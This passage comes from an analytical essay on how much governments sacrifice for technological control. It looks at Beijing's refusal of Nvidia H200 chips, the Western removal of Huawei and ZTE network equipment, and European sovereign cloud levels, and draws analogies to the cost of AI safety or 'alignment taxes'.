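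The stockpile in Hong Kong is the best evidence that Beijing had a choice. Even if all ten approved firms had received 10,000 chips each, which is probably too generous, the total would have been 100,000, a sixth of the stockpile. Nvidia had made the chips, Washington had approved sales and Chinese firms were asking for them, so the remaining obstacle was Beijing's permission.

But a refusal can have motives other than control. The H200 permission came out of trade talks, and Beijing might have been holding out for something better, such as newer chips or fewer restrictions on chipmaking machinery. Chinese firms had done much the same in 2025 with the RTX 6000D, a card Nvidia had cut down to satisfy American rules. They showed little interest in it because they hoped Washington would allow more powerful chips, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn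 of RTX PRO 5500s*, so that refusal was not a sacrifice for sovereignty. The reports on the H200 mostly attribute Beijing's caution to worry about depending on American technology, but they rely on anonymous sources, and the ministries concerned did not respond to Reuters.

### How much worse are the domestic chips?

How much China chose to sacrifice depends on which chips we compare. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are better than the H200, but American rules forbid their sale to China. Suppose a domestic chip does 60 units of work, an H200 does 80 and a Blackwell chip does 200. A Chinese firm using the domestic chip gets 140 fewer units than it would with Blackwell, but 120 of those are lost to the American rules and only 20 to Beijing's refusal of the H200. Comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's best therefore exaggerates China's voluntary sacrifice.

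The evidence on how far Chinese chips trail Nvidia's is mixed. Industry analysts told ABC News that Huawei's most advanced commercial AI chip series, the Ascend 950, is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. AsiaOne describes the H200 as having capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match, especially for training models with Nvidia's software. Both could be right, because two chips may have similar arithmetic speeds on paper while one is much easier to use for a large training run.

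The name "Ascend 950" also covers more than one product. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an article for the chip research newsletter SemiAnalysis, found many versions with different numbers of cores, amounts of memory and cache sizes, though some may exist only for testing. Only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks that Huawei gets meet the target specification. Others have defects, use too much power or run too slowly. Huawei sorts both parts into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, whereas Nvidia sorts only the processors. A comparison based on Huawei's best version could therefore understate the penalty for a buyer who gets a lower grade.

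Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but struggle with training, according to Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question. Training means making the model, which generally needs more computing power.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has been the main test case. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was real progress, but post-training only refines a model after its main training run, which is the hardest step. DeepSeek reportedly plans to do the main training run for its next model, V5, on Ascend chips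 (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*), probably in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Until DeepSeek or another developer completes a leading model's main training run on these chips, nobody can say how large the penalty for training on them is.

Software adds to the sacrifice. For years most developers tuned the programs that run large models to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so a firm that moves to Ascend has to rewrite and retune a lot of code. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chu (2026) describes this adaptation as slow work with high barriers and slow returns. In *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, Li (2026) took Beijing's decision in July to prepare to let in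 some H200s as a sign that developers still relied on CUDA. By October, however, Shan and Patel considered Huawei's ecosystem mature, crediting Ascend's strong foundations and the work DeepSeek's engineers were adding to them.

A firm can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. If a domestic chip does 60% of the work of an H200, a firm needs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, domestic chips to replace each H200. Under the conversion Leike proposed for alignment taxes, that is a tax of 67%. Huawei has taken this approach, announcing in September 2025 that it would roll out clusters of thousands of chips.

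That only works if the extra chips exist, and one industry analyst told ABC News that demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply. Suppose Chinese firms could use 100 units of computing and domestic factories can supply 60. Even if the domestic chips are as good as H200s, keeping out 40 units' worth of H200s leaves the country 40 units short. The firms can't replace the missing H200s with Ascends, because they are already buying all the Ascends they can get. While the shortage lasts, the penalty is probably much larger than you would estimate by comparing one chip with another.

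### The companies kept looking for Nvidia chips

Prices in the unofficial market give some idea of how much Chinese firms wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, a source told Reuters. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips.

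We can use the H200 prices to estimate crudely what the refusal cost. If a firm is willing to pay 6 million yuan for a server that used to cost 2 million, going without it costs the firm about 4 million. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would fill 75,000 such servers, so the total would be about 300 billion yuan, or roughly $45 billion. The true figure could be far lower, because the price would drop if that many servers arrived at once, and because 6 million yuan was an asking price that may include a charge for the seller's legal risk. It could also be higher, if large companies that avoid the unofficial market value the chips more than its customers do. Either way, most of the direct cost falls on companies.

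When a Chinese company buys an Ascend because its own government cut off the better option, the substitution is forced, just as it would be if Washington had cut it off. Only Beijing made a choice, and it did so without paying a $45 billion bill from its own budget. Beijing may still lose something, because having less computing power will probably slow China's AI industry and weaken its position against the United States. If Beijing cares about those things, it has made a real sacrifice, but nobody has measured how much it thinks it gave up.

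The companies also had ways to soften the policy. Small quantities of H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, and several recent smuggling cases involved Nvidia chips. Companies could also use chips abroad. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. A company that puts its H200s in a foreign data centre still gets the computing power, but China has less control over machines on another country's soil. This route may be narrowing too. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), another Global Times article, describes Washington as tightening restrictions on overseas computing access.

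Beijing built an exemption into the policy itself. It was willing to admit some H200s for training while pressing firms to use Chinese chips for inference. Analysts described the aim as to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?*. This split is useful because it gives a ceiling as well as a floor. Let *V* + *S* be what Beijing thinks it gains, in control and side benefits, each time a firm uses a domestic chip in place of an H200, and suppose this is about the same for both uses. If Beijing weighs the companies' losses at all, its decisions imply that

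$$C_{\text{inference}} \le V + S \le C_{\text{training}},$$

where each *C* is the cost of using the domestic chip for that purpose. Beijing thought the sacrifice worthwhile for inference, but not for the most urgent training. The ceiling applies only to the training runs that got H200s, since officials presumably admitted chips for the cases in which the penalty was highest.

That is roughly what the conditions reading predicts. Beijing insisted on domestic chips where they were a usable substitute and made exceptions where they weren't. The affordability reading fits less well, because the government made an exception for the use that matters most for building better AI.

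The companies' own orders complicate this division. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have ordered over 3 million units of the RTX PRO 5500, an Nvidia workstation card that American rules still allow, at about $11,400 each. According to Stan, they want the cards mainly for inference, for which domestic chips should be good enough. Evidently the companies either still prefer Nvidia's cards or can't get enough domestic chips.

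The size of these orders probably overstates the demand. Nvidia has warned that customers may receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards out of 3 million, which gives them a reason to order more than they need. Total Chinese orders have passed 6 million, about twice what Nvidia reportedly can make for the whole world in 2027. Even if real demand is much lower, the companies do not seem to have decided to sacrifice performance or supply for independence from Nvidia.

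### Paying for a penalty that should shrink

A sacrifice is easier to accept if it's temporary. Beijing has reason to hope that domestic chips will improve, and that they will improve faster if Chinese firms have to use them.

Let *c* be the penalty in the first year, and let *r* be the fraction of it that remains from one year to the next. Let *d* be the weight that a government puts on next year's costs compared with this year's. The total cost is

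$$c + c\,dr + c\,(dr)^2 + \dots = \frac{c}{1 - dr}.$$

Suppose the first year's penalty is 30 and *d* is 0.9. If the penalty is permanent, *r* is 1 and the total is 30/0.1 = 300. If the penalty halves every year, *r* is 0.5 and the total is 30/0.55 ≈ 55. A government that expects the penalty to halve is therefore making less than a fifth of the sacrifice an outsider would assume from the first year alone. The minimum value we can infer for control falls in the same proportion, even before we subtract any side benefits.

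DeepSeek's work with Huawei shows how using Chinese chips could reduce the penalty. Shan and Patel describe each company as supplying what the other lacks. Huawei has chips and basic software but no leading AI lab to prove that they work, while DeepSeek has models but can't buy the computing it needs. At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In December it released the code it uses in production to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other firms can now reuse this code, so part of the porting work has to be done only once. According to Hess's *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (2026), DeepSeek is also reportedly helping to shape the design of Huawei's future chips.

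If this is how the penalty shrinks, Beijing has a reason to keep out H200s even during a shortage. Admitting them would take few sales from Huawei today, since Huawei can sell everything it makes. But companies with plenty of Nvidia chips would have less reason to rewrite their software for Ascend, and Huawei would get less help with its next chips. Beijing may be accepting the shortage to avoid depending on Nvidia for longer.

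An obvious risk of the plan is that Nvidia is improving too. Two of the sources behind the Reuters report on the RTX orders expect Nvidia to devote much of its manufacturing capacity from 2027 to Rubin, its next platform for large data centres. Huawei could catch up with the H200 and still be as far behind the best American chips as before. That would increase China's chosen sacrifice only if Washington allowed China to buy the better chips, since otherwise China would not be choosing to forgo them.

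The side benefits are large and hard to separate from control, because the same factories produce both. A successful chip industry brings profits, skilled jobs and perhaps exports, all of which belong in *S*. It also gives China a supply that Washington can't cut off, which belongs in *V*. Investors see commercial value in the industry. After DeepSeek released its inference code, shares in several companies connected with Huawei's computing business rose by the daily limit on Chinese exchanges.

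If a neutral country could offer H200-class chips that Washington couldn't block, Beijing's response would help separate the two motives. A government that cared only about control would buy them, while one that wanted an industry would still favour Huawei. No such supplier exists. Making an advanced AI chip takes suppliers in several countries, as ABC News points out, so even Huawei's chips don't offer complete independence.

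A safety tax would be easiest to compare with the chip penalty if it also fell with practice. Part of it might, such as the cost of developing a safety technique that every later model can reuse. But if Cotton-Barratt is right about when the tax peaks, it may rise for some time before it falls, and China's willingness to accept a shrinking penalty is little evidence that it would accept a growing one. Beijing also expects its sacrifice to strengthen China against the United States, as the rivalry reading would predict, whereas a government might expect a safety tax to weaken it against its rivals.

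### What would separate choice from necessity

Nvidia stopped shipping in November, which makes it unclear again whether China's sacrifice is chosen or forced. If Nvidia stopped because Beijing wouldn't let the chips in, Beijing's refusal is still the real obstacle, and Chinese firms are still bearing the consequences of its choice. If Nvidia stopped because of pressure from Washington, purchases of domestic chips since then are forced, whatever Beijing would have preferred. The orders Chinese companies place in 2027 could look the same in both cases.

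The halt also shows why a government might refuse chips it badly needs. Washington had barred the H200 and then allowed it, and a cautious buyer would have expected it to change course again. A country that had built its AI industry on H200s would now be looking for replacements. Refusing the chips to avoid that position is still a chosen sacrifice. But the threat was unusually clear because the United States had already cut China off once, so Beijing didn't have to rely on forecasts of the harm. A government deciding whether to make sacrifices for alignment would probably have much weaker evidence.

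An offer of better chips would show more about how much Beijing values control and side benefits. If Washington allowed sales of Blackwell chips and Beijing refused those too, it would be giving up much more performance, so the minimum value we could infer would be higher. If Beijing accepted them, we could infer a maximum, and we would have more reason to suspect that it had turned down the H200s partly to get something better. The test would be clearer if Washington also promised to keep allowing the sales for several years. If Beijing believed the promise and still refused, that would point towards industrial policy, because fear of being cut off could no longer explain the refusal.

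We can judge whether a company chose the sacrifice by what it buys when neither government interferes. An AI developer that could import as many H200s as it liked, but chose Ascends that performed worse at the same price, would have shown that it was willing to give up performance for control itself. DeepSeek comes closest to this. Officials said it was among the firms that could buy some H200s, yet it reportedly still plans to train V5 on Huawei's chips. But it can't buy all the computing power it needs, and Shan and Patel mention pressure from inside and outside the company to build an all-Chinese system. If Nvidia's shipments have not resumed by the time DeepSeek trains V5, we will learn from its use of Ascends how good Huawei's chips have become, but not what DeepSeek would have given up to use them.

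## Bans on Huawei and ZTE: who paid for replacement?

The Chinese government could refuse Nvidia's chips while Chinese companies bore most of the direct cost. Western governments were in a similar position when they decided to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from telecom networks, because private operators owned nearly all of it. Britain left the cost to those operators. The United States promised to repay small carriers from a public fund, but took four years to provide enough money. The European Union first asked its members to restrict high-risk vendors, and is now negotiating a law that would make such restrictions mandatory, mostly at the operators' expense.

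The cost depends on which parts of a network a ban covers. A mobile network has a core, the central systems that route traffic and manage subscribers, and a radio access network, mainly the base stations at mast sites. Transport networks carry traffic between sites, and fixed networks bring broadband to homes and offices. The core is the most sensitive part, but there are far more base stations, and they cost more to replace.

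### Britain: operators paid

In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei to stay, within limits. Operators had to keep high-risk vendors out of the core and away from sensitive sites, and reduce those vendors' share of the access network to 35% within three years. In July the government banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

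Between January and July 2020, it was mainly American policy that changed. In May Washington barred Huawei from using American technology to make its chips. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, whose security the centre could not vouch for. Huawei's equipment was therefore a worse option by July, and giving it up was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in January. The ban also relieved pressure on ministers from Washington and from rebels in their own party. It therefore doesn't show that ministers had come to value control much more than they did in January.

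Oliver Dowden, then the digital secretary, told the House of Commons that the January limits would cost up to £1 billion and delay 5G by a year. He said the July ban would raise the total to up to £2 billion and the delay to two to three years. The government did not offer to reimburse the operators. Later that year it announced £250 million to develop alternative suppliers, but this was an eighth of the upper cost estimate and was partly industrial policy.

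The operators may have paid less than £2 billion. Strand Consult, a Danish telecoms consultancy and longtime critic of Chinese vendors, cites an investor call on January 30, 2020, in which BT, the former state monopoly, said it expected to spend about £100 million a year for five years, or 2.4% of its yearly capital spending on networks. Most of this was planned investment that BT would now make earlier. Strand Consult treats the figure as evidence that the ban was cheap in practice, but BT gave it two days after the January decision, so it was a forecast for that milder policy. In July BT said it could absorb the ban within the same £500 million. That was also a forecast, but BT had good reason to complain about the cost, which makes the low figure more credible.

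BT's point about timing affects any estimate of the premium. Suppose a base station costs £50,000 and lasts ten years. An operator that replaces it three years early loses about three-tenths of the station's working life, worth roughly £15,000. It would have spent the other £35,000 anyway. Counting the full £50,000 as the cost of the ban, as a headline might, overstates the sacrifice more than threefold.

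When the government issued its legally binding orders in October 2022, it relaxed two interim deadlines. Operators got until the end of 2023, instead of January 2023, to remove Huawei equipment from their core networks, and until October 2023 to meet the 35% limit in full-fibre broadband networks. The pandemic and supply shortages had slowed the work, and ministers wanted to avoid disrupting services. They kept the final deadline of 2027.

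Nobody knows how much of the predicted delay to 5G happened. Britain is not among Europe's strongest 5G markets, but Strand Consult blames this on long merger reviews, during which operators held back investment.

### The United States: the public fund that ran short

The large American carriers had hardly any Huawei or ZTE equipment. Small rural carriers had bought it because it was cheap. In March 2020, Congress decided that the government should pay them to replace it. That September, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, reported that carriers expected replacement to cost about $1.8 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December and allowed carriers with up to 10 million customers to apply.

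The estimate was far too low. Carriers applied for about $5.6 billion, and after reviewing the claims the FCC put the reasonable cost at $4.98 billion. This left a shortfall of $3.08 billion, so from 2022 the FCC could reimburse only about 40% of approved costs. Many carriers couldn't finish within the one year allowed, and the FCC repeatedly extended their deadlines. Some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their rural networks.

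Congress did not close the gap until December 2024, when it used the annual defence bill to let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC was to repay the loan with the proceeds from auctioning radio spectrum. Those proceeds are still public money, because the government would otherwise have kept them.

In 2020 Congress agreed to pay $1.9 billion, which it thought was the full price, so control and side benefits together must have been worth at least that much to it. By 2024 it knew the true price was $4.98 billion, but much of the first sum was already gone. Its decision that year showed that finishing the job was worth another $3.08 billion to it, but not whether it would have paid the full price at the start.

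Some of that value had little to do with Chinese influence. Rural voters would keep their phone service and get newer equipment, and Congress would avoid bankrupting firms that had followed the government's own instructions. But Congress wasn't simply protecting a national champion, because no large American company makes the base stations that replaced Huawei's. The main alternatives came from Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Britain wasn't simply protecting a national champion either, so both cases are better evidence about control than China's purchases of domestic chips.

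The programme was also small. The whole $4.98 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of annual federal spending. Strand Consult warns against using the programme as a model for Europe, because it covered small rural operators and no nationwide network. The programme shows that a government will pay a bill of this size itself, but not that it would pay to replace a whole country's networks.

### Europe: from a voluntary toolbox to a binding law

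The EU began with a 5G toolbox, published in January 2020, which recommends that members assess their suppliers, restrict the risky ones and avoid relying on a single vendor. The toolbox is not legally binding, as BISI's *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* points out. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 members had used their powers to restrict high-risk vendors, according to the European Commission. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 that they would remove Chinese components from the core network by the end of 2026 and replace critical management software in the access network by the end of 2029.

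Strand Consult estimates that high-risk vendors supplied about 30% of the EU's 5G equipment at the start of 2026, down from about 45% a few years earlier. More than 95% of mobile cores already came from other vendors. The share of 5G equipment from high-risk vendors varied widely between countries, with 70% in Austria, 67% in Bulgaria, 65% in Hungary and 58% in Germany. Of roughly 100 networks in the EU, 60 had no equipment from these vendors, while about 30 relied on them for between 35% and 100% of their radio access network.

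The owners of those 30 networks had a choice. They knew about the toolbox, and many still upgraded from 4G to 5G with Huawei. Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* calls this a "willful mistake" and argues that the operators should bear the consequences. Their choice shows that they did not think avoiding Huawei was worth the extra cost, even with the risk of a later ban.

Vodafone was willing to pay for part of the replacement. In February 2020 its managers told investors that they would remove Huawei equipment from the company's European core networks within five years, for about €200 million, but could not justify rapidly replacing modern 4G equipment in the access network. Strand Consult thinks that Vodafone would have spent much of the €200 million on upgrades anyway. Even so, the company chose the cheaper and narrower of the two replacements, as the conditions reading would predict.

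In January 2026 the Commission proposed to end this unevenness. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, would require mobile operators to remove high-risk vendors from key parts of 5G networks (Cullen International, *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 European Commission proposes mandatory phase out*, 2026). They would have at most 36 months after the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers. According to VinciWorks' *Cybersecurity Act 2 and the Digital Networks Act*, the Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later, and operators could not install new equipment from a listed supplier in the meantime.

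The Commission considered turning the toolbox into law but preferred a broader framework that also covers other critical sectors, such as energy and transport.

### Why the European estimates differ

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the cost to mobile operators at €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years, about €10–13 billion in total. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) puts it at €30–40 billion, with a central estimate of €35 billion. GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body.

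| Replacement cost, € billion | European Commission | GSMA Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks | about 10–13 | 16–22 |
| Fixed networks | no estimate | up to 5 |
| Transport networks | no estimate | 9–12 |
| Total | about 10–13 | 30–40 |

Much of the gap exists because the two totals cover different networks, as Huang (2026) reported in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*. The midpoints of their ranges are about €23 billion apart. Fixed and transport networks, which the Commission left out, account for €16 billion of that, or roughly two-thirds. The rest comes from different estimates for mobile networks.

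Each figure comes from a party with an interest in it, including the Commission, which wants its law to pass. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft of the law's assessment and approved a later one with reservations, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*. GSMA Intelligence complains that the Commission did not use operators' data and that nobody independent has validated its figures.

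Deutsche Telekom, Fastweb, MEO, Orange, Telefónica, United Group and Vodafone commissioned and sponsored the GSMA study. These seven operator groups would have to pay for the replacement, and they estimated their own costs. GSMA Intelligence averaged their estimates and extended them to the rest of the EU. The seven groups have 258 million of the EU's 588 million mobile connections, so the costs for more than half of the market are extrapolated.

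For the lower figure, GSMA Intelligence checked whether each unsurveyed operator had launched a network with a high-risk vendor in the past ten years. If so, it assumed the operator's cost per connection would equal the surveyed average. If the operator had used only other vendors, it assumed no cost, and where it had no data, it used an average of the two groups. For the upper figure, it gave every unsurveyed operator the surveyed average. The upper figure is probably too high, because 71% of the surveyed operators had launched a network with a high-risk vendor, compared with 51% of the others.

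Strand Consult objects that this method treats an operator with 30% Chinese equipment like one with 100%, which is a fair objection for the operators outside the survey. Strand Consult also says that GSMA Intelligence spreads the cost over all operators, but that is true only of the upper figure. The lower figure includes no cost for operators with 118 million mobile connections.

The more important objection is that much of the €35 billion may pay for equipment that operators would have bought within a few years even without the law. This rests on Strand Consult's claim that governments have generally told operators to stop buying from high-risk vendors and to replace old equipment as they modernise. GSMA Intelligence counts the purchase and installation of new equipment but does not appear to subtract the later purchases this would save. However, it also leaves out some costs, including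 service disruption and higher electricity use.

Strand Consult puts the replacement cost in Germany at €2.5 billion, or €29 per person, though its inputs of about 46,000 sites with Huawei equipment at €50,000 each give €2.3 billion. Germany's share of high-risk equipment is nearly twice the EU average, so a crude estimate for the whole EU is about €15 per person, or €7 billion for 450 million people. This is less than half of the GSMA study's lower figure for mobile networks, though it covers only radio equipment.

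Strand Consult plays down how hard this would be for individual companies. It puts Deutsche Telekom's share of the German cost at €1.1 billion and the company's normal spending on German radio networks at €300 million a year. To meet a three-year deadline, the company would need to spend its entire €900 million radio budget for those years on replacement and find another €200 million.

A third estimate comes from the accounting network KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents Chinese companies. MLex's *Excluding Chinese suppliers under Cybersecurity Act risks costs to EU, says report* (2026) gives their total as up to €367.8 billion over five years. That figure covers many sectors and includes wider economic losses. Telecoms account for about €57 billion of it.

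### A one-off cost, or a lasting one?

The GSMA study also predicts that the ban would make equipment permanently more expensive, by 24% for mobile networks, 19% for fixed and 10% for transport. If operators kept to their planned purchases, this would add €8.5 billion to the €35 billion cost between 2027 and 2030, and €24 billion by 2035. The premium, mostly one-off until then, would become an ongoing one.

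GSMA Intelligence got these percentages by treating the ban like a merger. It assumed that Huawei's sales would go to the remaining vendors in proportion to their current shares. Customers would then have fewer alternatives, so a vendor that raised its prices would lose fewer of them, and higher prices would become more profitable. Competition authorities use the same calculation to decide which mergers to examine more closely. GSMA Intelligence acknowledges that the calculation does not predict actual prices, partly because it leaves out new competitors and existing ones that expand.

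Strand Consult doubts that prices would rise this much. Europe accounts for only about 12% of world demand for radio access equipment, and prices have generally fallen over two decades, even as the number of major suppliers shrank from more than twenty to a handful. But better technology could have lowered prices despite weaker competition, so the trend doesn't show that losing another supplier is harmless. The danger is greatest in narrow markets such as passive optical equipment, which connects homes to fibre. Three high-risk vendors hold 70% of that market worldwide, and without them Nokia would be the only large supplier.

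### The operators' protest and the governments' retreat

On September 15, 2026, the lobby group Connect Europe released an open letter in which 17 chief executives of European telecom companies warned that the new rules could cost the sector up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). This is not an independent estimate, since it matches the top of the GSMA range and the signatories included the heads of Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, three of the study's sponsors. The executives said the cost would drain money needed for fibre, 5G and 6G, according to Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions after European telecom firms warn* (2026). China's foreign ministry quickly cited the letter as proof that the EU was harming itself.

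Individual operators have made similar complaints. Drei Austria told Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that a forced replacement of equipment at several thousand mobile sites would cost several hundred million euros (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move*, 2026). Its competitor Magenta pointed out that Austria's regulator had approved the equipment in its network.

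The law has not passed, and the institutions disagree about how fast operators should act. The European Parliament would cut the deadline to two years, while Spain wanted four, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo para que las* (2026). A draft from the EU's governments would make the 36 months flexible, depending on the risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*. Strand Consult expects the law to take effect in 2028, which would give operators until about 2031.

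The Commission also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, which would have let the EU treat suppliers with ties to those countries as high-risk. At the end of November the governments dropped this idea because they feared economic retaliation from China, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*. They kept the power to ban individual companies. Huawei could therefore still face exclusion, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

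So the governments gave up naming China, which might have led it to retaliate against their whole economies, and kept the measure that would mostly cost telecom operators. This is only weak evidence that governments are more generous with other people's money, because naming China would have added little while the EU could still ban Huawei and ZTE by name.

### Did bans come first where they were cheap?

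If governments respond to cost, we would expect early bans where there was little Chinese equipment to remove. The United States fits, since its large carriers had almost none. EU countries that acted late also tend to have a lot of it, but this comparison is partly circular because acting early reduces how much a country has today. To test this, we need to know how much each country had before it acted.

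Denmark is the best counterexample. Two of its three nationwide networks, with about 62% of mobile subscribers, once relied entirely on high-risk vendors. Both switched vendors as they upgraded to 5G, and in June 2026 the measurement firm OpenSignal ranked Danish mobile networks first among 29 European countries. Spain is an exception in the other direction because it asked for more time than the Commission had proposed, even though only 24% of its equipment comes from high-risk vendors, below the EU average.

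Timing probably affected the cost of replacement more than the amount of equipment did. The Danish operators switched when they were about to buy new equipment anyway, so they gave up little beyond any discount Huawei would have offered. German operators that bought Huawei's 5G equipment at the same point in the cycle would now have to discard it early. If alignment works in a similar way, developers would give up much less by including a precaution when they design a new model than by adding it to a finished system.

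The availability of substitutes helps explain why the same government treats different equipment differently. In July 2020 Britain banned new Huawei equipment for 5G from the end of the year, but gave full-fibre operators up to two years to stop buying from Huawei, because ministers feared leaving them with a single large supplier. The Commission's proposal similarly sets a deadline for mobile networks but leaves the one for fixed networks until later. Substitutes can't explain why Denmark moved before Germany, since both could buy from Ericsson and Nokia.

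There is no sign that compensation made bans come sooner. Britain acted in the same year as the United States without offering any. Once Washington had promised to pay, the speed of removal depended on how quickly Congress provided the money, and rural carriers waited years for it. Compensation may still make a ban fairer or easier to pass, but a government that promises it and then underfunds it can remove equipment more slowly than one that offers operators only a long deadline.

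### When someone else pays

A government that orders others to pay may still care about their costs, but probably less than about its own. Let *a* be the share of the cost *C* that the government pays itself, and let *w* be the weight it gives to a pound that someone else pays, from 0 (it doesn't care) to 1 (it cares as much as about its own money). It will go ahead if

$$V + S \ge C\,[a + w(1-a)],$$

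where *V* is again the value of control and *S* the value of side benefits. In Britain *a* was close to 0 and the official estimate of *C* was £2 billion. If ministers cared about operators' costs as much as their own, control and side benefits were worth at least £2 billion to them. If *w* was 0.1, the ban shows only that they were worth £200 million. In the American case *a* was 1 for the final $3.08 billion, so the value of *w* makes no difference.

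The EU's proposal is closer to the British case. The Commission expects the whole package to cost the EU's cybersecurity agency up to €161 million over five years, and national authorities up to €80 million for supervision. These costs total about 2% of what the Commission expects mobile operators to pay, and much of the money would fund tasks unrelated to Huawei.

The proposal also has larger side benefits. The Commission expects investment in trusted suppliers to grow by up to €2 billion a year during the transition, and two of the largest such suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia, are European. It also promises businesses savings of up to €14.6 billion from simpler rules. Those savings don't belong in *S*, even though they appear to more than cover the cost of replacement, because the EU could simplify its rules without banning anyone.

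Voters may hardly notice the cost to operators. GSMA Intelligence thinks competition will keep operators from raising prices much, so they will cut investment instead. Customers would then get slower networks and later upgrades, which few of them would connect with a security law. A fund like the American one, by contrast, appears in a budget and competes with other programmes for money.

There are also reasonable arguments for making operators pay. They chose the equipment and benefited from its low price, and those that kept buying Huawei after 2020 had been warned. Refunding them would reward them for ignoring the toolbox, while the Danish operators that switched early would get nothing. A government could therefore value control very highly and still refuse to compensate operators.

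Whether governments or companies pay matters for alignment because governments can also make AI developers pay for safety. The British and European record suggests that when ministers take a danger seriously, they will order private companies to spend billions on addressing it. It doesn't show that they would spend similar sums of public money on alignment research, or accept slower AI in their own armed forces.

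Cases in which the government owns the equipment would provide better evidence. A ministry that replaced working Huawei equipment in its own police or railway networks, before any law required it and without extra money from the treasury, would have to give up something else it wanted. Germany is a weaker test, because the state owns more than a quarter of Deutsche Telekom. On Strand Consult's figures, the state's share of the company's replacement cost would be about €300 million. Germany has moved slowly, as we would expect if owners dislike paying, but it also exports a great deal to China, so we can't tell which reason mattered more.

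The negotiations over CSA2 could provide a cleaner test. Requiring governments to compensate operators from national budgets would change neither the total cost nor the danger from Huawei, so governments that cared equally about all costs would have little reason to change the deadline. If they asked for a longer one once they had to pay, that would show they had been giving the operators' costs less weight than their own.

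## Sovereign cloud in Europe: how large a cost was accepted?

Private operators owned most of the Huawei equipment that Western governments wanted removed, so the bans provide little evidence of what governments would themselves pay. Cloud computing is a better test. Ministries, hospitals and city councils use their own budgets to rent computing power and software. American services are still on sale, so a public body that leaves one for a more expensive European service is choosing to make a sacrifice.

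Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Centre for European Reform (CER, 2026). European governments worry that American authorities could use the 2018 Cloud Act to demand their data, or that the US government could order a provider to cut them off.

The Commission proposed the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, and it was still going through the legislature in mid-November, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The largest sums in the debate are therefore forecasts, and the known payments are much smaller.

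### Four levels of control

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would create four levels of assurance for cloud services. Every public body would need at least level 1. Bodies whose work helps preserve public order, in areas such as defence, justice, energy or health, would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on a risk assessment that each member state carries out every two years.

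The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes who could currently meet each level and estimates how much public-sector work would need it.

| Level | Main requirements | Who could meet it now | Assumed share of public-sector uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A secure service run from data centres in the EU; the provider assesses itself | Large American providers, generally | 70% |
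| 2 | Safeguards against foreign interference, checked by an outside auditor | Joint ventures between American and European companies, and foreign companies that can show there is no interference | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, EU staff, data kept in the EU, security code open to audit | European providers that can show a high degree of control over their software | 9% |
| 4 | As level 3, with stricter security certification and effective EU control of the software | Some new European services, for some kinds of cloud | 1% |

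In a typical level 2 joint venture, European shareholders own the majority, European staff run the service, and the American partner supplies the underlying software. The European partner controls the security layer. This reduces the risk of foreign access, but the venture still depends on American software updates.

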